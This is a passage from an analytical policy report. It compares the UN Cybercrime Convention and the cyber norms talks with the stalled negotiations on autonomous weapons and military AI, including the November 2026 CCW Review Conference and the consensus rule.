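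### What the treaty requires and what it leaves alone

A state that joins must criminalise acts including breaking into computer systems, interfering with data, online fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material. It must also give its police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and help other parties that ask for such evidence. The duty to share evidence goes well beyond hacking. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* describes the treaty as the first global framework for electronic evidence on all serious offences, which the treaty defines as those carrying a maximum sentence of at least four years.

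The convention has no rules on what armed forces or intelligence agencies may do abroad. It requires states to outlaw intrusions committed "without right", which lawyers usually read as excluding officials acting with their government's authority. Ukraine could ask Russia for evidence against the officers accused of attacking Ukraine's grid, but Russia could refuse by claiming that cooperation would harm its own security. The convention would have made little difference to any of the three infrastructure cases.

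The cybercrime treaty shows that states can agree on binding cyber treaties, but it is only weak evidence that they would agree to one governing their own conduct. Most of the obstacles in the cyber norms talks were absent or smaller in the cybercrime negotiations. No state had a veto, the major powers gave up almost no freedom of action, and a government's criminal code is much easier to inspect than its stock of hacking tools. States also disagreed, as they had in the norms talks, about whether new law was needed. Western governments defended the Budapest Convention much as they had defended existing international law in the GGEs, but they still accepted a new treaty. That disagreement seems easier to overcome when a treaty does not govern a state's own operations.

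### The human rights dispute

Unusually, human rights groups and technology companies opposed the convention together. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Calls on Member States Not to Support the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2024) warned that it would help governments watch and prosecute human rights defenders abroad. This worry centers on the broad duty to share evidence, because a government can make criticism of its leaders a "serious" crime by attaching a four-year sentence to it. The Record's *Controversial UN cybercrime treaty clears final hurdle before full vote* quotes EFF's Karen Gullo as saying that states get a "huge amount of leeway" over whether to require safeguards. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, objected that states could use the treaty to prosecute researchers who look for security flaws.

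In *Human rights must be protected*, a statement to the UN in November 2024, the British diplomat Liz Page replied that the safeguards legally bind every party and that domestic law cannot override them. She added that Britain would not cooperate with any country that ignored them. American officials also wanted more governments to act on US arrest warrants, and they wanted a say in how the treaty develops.

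Page is right about the text, but the critics mostly doubt that governments will follow it, and she conceded that a few governments had already tried to deny or avoid the obligations. A British refusal to cooperate would not help a dissident whose data passes between two governments that both ignore the safeguards. Those governments could cooperate without a UN treaty, so the convention adds harm by making their cooperation easier and giving it legitimacy. Until the treaty is operating, it is hard to say how large that harm will be.

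### Signed widely, ratified by three

Seventy-two states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, which Tennant of GI-TOC called an unexpectedly high level of support. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*), including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States backed the text in 2024 but has not signed.

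Signing the convention does not make a state a party to it. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies or otherwise joins. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified, so it does not yet bind any state. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, expected ratification to take several years.

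Russia is not fully satisfied with the treaty. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Moscow wanted it to cover extremism and subversion, and that Russia plans to ratify with reservations. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, and Propp sees this as another chance for Russia to advance its agenda. States have not yet agreed on rules for the body that will oversee the treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, attribute this mainly to a dispute over the role of outside organisations.

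The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists reservations by all three states that ratified early. All three opted out of the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected three articles outright, including the one on child sexual abuse material, as contrary to Islamic law and to its own legislation and values.

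## Whether the same obstacles block a treaty on military AI

The third step of the argument is that military AI shares the obstacles that held back the cyber talks. The talks on autonomous weapons have gone on long enough to test this claim. Parties to the CCW first discussed these weapons in 2014, and the weapons GGE began work in 2017.

### Two uses of the cyber comparison

Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems-but Not Cyber-Weapons?*, found it puzzling that governments were discussing a treaty on weapons that barely existed, but had little interest in one on cyber weapons, which they were already using. Anderson, an American law professor, offered some tentative explanations. Many states could build cyber weapons, so each had to consider what it would give up under a treaty. Only a handful could build autonomous weapons, which gave the rest an interest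 in restraining those few. States can also agree more easily on sweeping principles for a weapon that nobody has yet. And some European governments, feeling safe under American protection, may have just adopted whatever cause the campaigners chose.

Anderson overstates the contrast, since Russia had been asking for limits on information weapons since 1998. He thought states were right to hold back from cyber treaties and should do the same with autonomous weapons, for which he considered a treaty premature by many years. He wanted common standards to grow out of states' legal reviews of particular weapons. His conclusion is close to that of the argument from the cyber talks, but he didn't base it on their failure.

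*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, makes a more hopeful comparison. It draws lessons from the cyber norms for talks on military AI, including on accountability and confidence-building.

### The consensus rule at the November 2026 conference

Like the cyber GGEs, the weapons GGE works by consensus, but it is open to every CCW party, while the cyber groups were small. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*, its last mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. CCW parties then had to decide the next step at their Review Conference in November.

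In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), the United States and Russia had already made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

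The conference opened on 16 November and ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. It describes the changes in wording as follows.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
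| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
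| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes IHL, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably.

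Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. What the United States did on the last night is less clear. Activists blamed both countries, but ABC News attributed most of the obstruction over the years to Russia.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners think. The General Assembly also used "elaborate" when it set up the talks that produced the binding cybercrime convention. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" was probably the bigger concession, because an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. States still have to agree on its legal form, and any one of them can block a protocol.

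The consensus rule explains more of the deadlock over military AI than of the deadlock in the cyber talks. According to Løvold, a clear majority at the conference initially backed negotiating a binding protocol, so a vote would probably have started negotiations.

The rule doesn't explain why Russia and the United States objected. Each CCW party chooses which protocols to join, so both could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out of it. They may have expected a treaty to put pressure on them even if they never joined.

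### Russia and the United States on the same side

Russia wanted a treaty in the cyber talks and the United States did not, but both oppose one on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, they voted with Belarus, Israel and North Korea against a resolution that called on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations".

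Russia's two positions are consistent if governments favour limits on technologies in which they are behind and resist limits on others. In 1998 the United States was well ahead in information technology. Russia is now one of the leading developers of AI weapons and, like the United States, wants fewer limits on them, according to ABC News.

This also fits Anderson's idea that states without autonomous weapons want to restrain those that have them. His other suggestion, that governments become more careful once a weapon exists, fits only partly. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that states with strong militaries have seen how well AI works on the battlefield and are now cautious about new law or opposed to it. Most other governments still want negotiations, even though activists say armed drones have already attacked targets on their own in a few conflicts.

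China publicly supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but Just Security expects it to be wary of anything that would quickly constrain its own forces. China risks little by supporting a treaty as long as Russia and the United States are likely to block it, so we can't learn much from its position yet.

The major powers' wish to keep their freedom of action is therefore at least as big an obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons as it was to one on cyber. Russia and China already wanted a cyber treaty, so a change in US policy might have been enough to start negotiations. For negotiations on autonomous weapons to start, the United States and Russia would both have to change their policies.

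### Checking what a weapon decides for itself

Suppose a treaty required a human to approve every strike, and inspectors examined two drones of the same model. One waits for an operator's approval before attacking a tank, while the other attacks at once. The inspectors might find the same camera, processor and warhead in both, because the difference is in the software. A government would be reluctant to show them the code, and could load a different version the next day. Wreckage from a strike might not reveal whether a person or the software had picked the target.

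Anderson raised further difficulties. A weapon may be autonomous when shooting down missiles but not when attacking people. An operator can in principle override some ship defences but would rarely have time to. Software that learns can behave in ways its designers did not predict. Because self-driving cars use much the same technology, finding that technology in a factory is little proof that the factory makes autonomous weapons. Anderson concluded that states could sign a treaty and go on developing the weapons in secret.

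Cyber weapons pose much the same problem, but physical weapons leave more evidence. Someone has to build, store and launch a drone, and Anderson expected attacks by autonomous weapons to be easier to attribute than cyber attacks. He also noted that, unlike malware, these weapons can't copy themselves and spread. A treaty could use these differences by limiting what the weapons may attack, or where. If a state had promised to use them only against vehicles, outsiders might notice a pattern of attacks on people, but they would struggle to prove that no human had ordered the attacks.

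Some weapons treaties also operate without inspections, including the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Governments could accept that because an army would gain little by cheating. They are likely to want much more proof of compliance for autonomous weapons if they come to think these weapons decide battles.

Verification is a problem in both fields, but there is little sign that it has determined the outcome in either. In November 2026 states were still arguing about whether to negotiate at all.

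### Agreement on existing law, disagreement on new law

The two fields differ most in their disputes over existing law. In 2017 the fifth cyber GGE failed partly because its members could not agree to name IHL. That same year, the weapons GGE agreed by consensus that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones. When China's delegate raised concerns about the reference, others replied that the CCW was already about armed conflict. It would have been hard to argue there, as Cuba did about cyberspace, that mentioning the laws of war would turn a peaceful domain into a battlefield. By 2019 the weapons GGE had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which, like the eleven cyber norms, are not binding. They include the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

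States still disagree about whether existing law is enough. Anderson thought it was. Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control", but he objected that this would either repeat IHL or conflict with it. He argued that what matters under IHL is a weapon's effects, so if a machine could hit a military target with less harm to civilians than a soldier could, requiring the soldier would increase that harm. Supporters of the rule often appeal to human dignity. They think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, however accurate it is, so better technology would not resolve their objection.

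SIPRI describes growing support for a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and the second would restrict all others. States disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

The first tier should be easier for the major powers to accept, because using such weapons is already illegal. For the same reason it might add little, like the cyber norm on critical infrastructure, but a treaty could still help by specifying which weapons are illegal to use. The second tier would create new duties that reduce Russia's and the United States' freedom of action. One draft at the November conference reportedly had the new agreement mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

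So the third step holds in a weaker form for this obstacle. States in the weapons talks rarely argue over whether IHL applies, but they still disagree about whether to add to it.

### Can the majority go ahead alone?

The October committee resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, so more than four-fifths of the UN's members voted for negotiations. The cybercrime negotiations began with fewer than half as many votes. The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace never had a majority this large in favor of negotiations, which is a fair objection to comparing them with military AI.

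However, the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government could vote for it without wanting a binding treaty. Voting yes also did not commit a government to joining any instrument that resulted.

If the supporters do want a treaty, they have several ways around the weapons GGE. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, points to Article 8 of the CCW. Under it, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, a negotiating conference open to every state meets. But the conference adopts protocols in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim a veto at the end of the process.

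Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten restrictions on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and they signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined. Another option for autonomous weapons is the General Assembly, which could give a negotiating committee a voting rule like the one used for the cybercrime convention.

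These routes avoid the veto, but they can't make anyone join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025 five European states bordering Russia announced they would leave it because they feared an attack by a country still free to use mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem from the start. Many armies had also come to think they could do without anti-personnel mines, while the leading military powers expect AI to become more important.

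A treaty without these powers could still be worth having. It would bind its members, and it might make other states more reluctant to sell or use autonomous weapons. The landmine ban seems to have had a similar effect on the United States, which restricted its use of mines for some years without joining. It is hard to say how much such a treaty would achieve, because the states most likely to join are mostly not the ones most likely to use the weapons.

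### Military AI beyond weapons

Military AI includes more than autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked for informal exchanges on the whole subject, and states held them in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security reports that most states there wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many saw an OEWG as the obvious choice. Several wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures and how to design responsible systems. That agenda is closer to the work of the cyber OEWGs than to a treaty negotiation.

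The United States stayed away from the exchanges, having voted against the resolution that set them up. It argued that having the UN determine the future of AI would grossly violate national sovereignty. Its opposition goes further here than on cyber, where it has opposed a treaty but still took part in the talks. It has also suspended the work it led on a political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

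Russia voted against the resolution too, but it came to Geneva and submitted a paper. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and suggested holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus. Just Security called the suggestion perhaps mischievous, because American objections had kept the Commission from meeting formally in 2026. China voted for the resolution and supported a new process.

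Governments already discuss military AI in several forums. The Netherlands started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, and Kenya is due to host the fourth in April 2027. Russia was not invited to the earlier summits and called the series "destructive". The General Assembly's disarmament committee meets in October, so in 2026 supporters of an OEWG had to either propose one before the CCW conference or wait for the conference's result. Just Security wrote in July that a universal process might not come in the near term.

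The obstacles to a binding treaty are probably greater for military AI as a whole than for weapons alone. Planning software can run on ordinary computers, so verification would be about as hard as it is for cyber tools. A treaty would also affect much more of what armed forces do. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join an OEWG, because they could block any outcome they disliked. Supporters may have to accept this veto to get both countries to take part, but it would make binding rules less likely.
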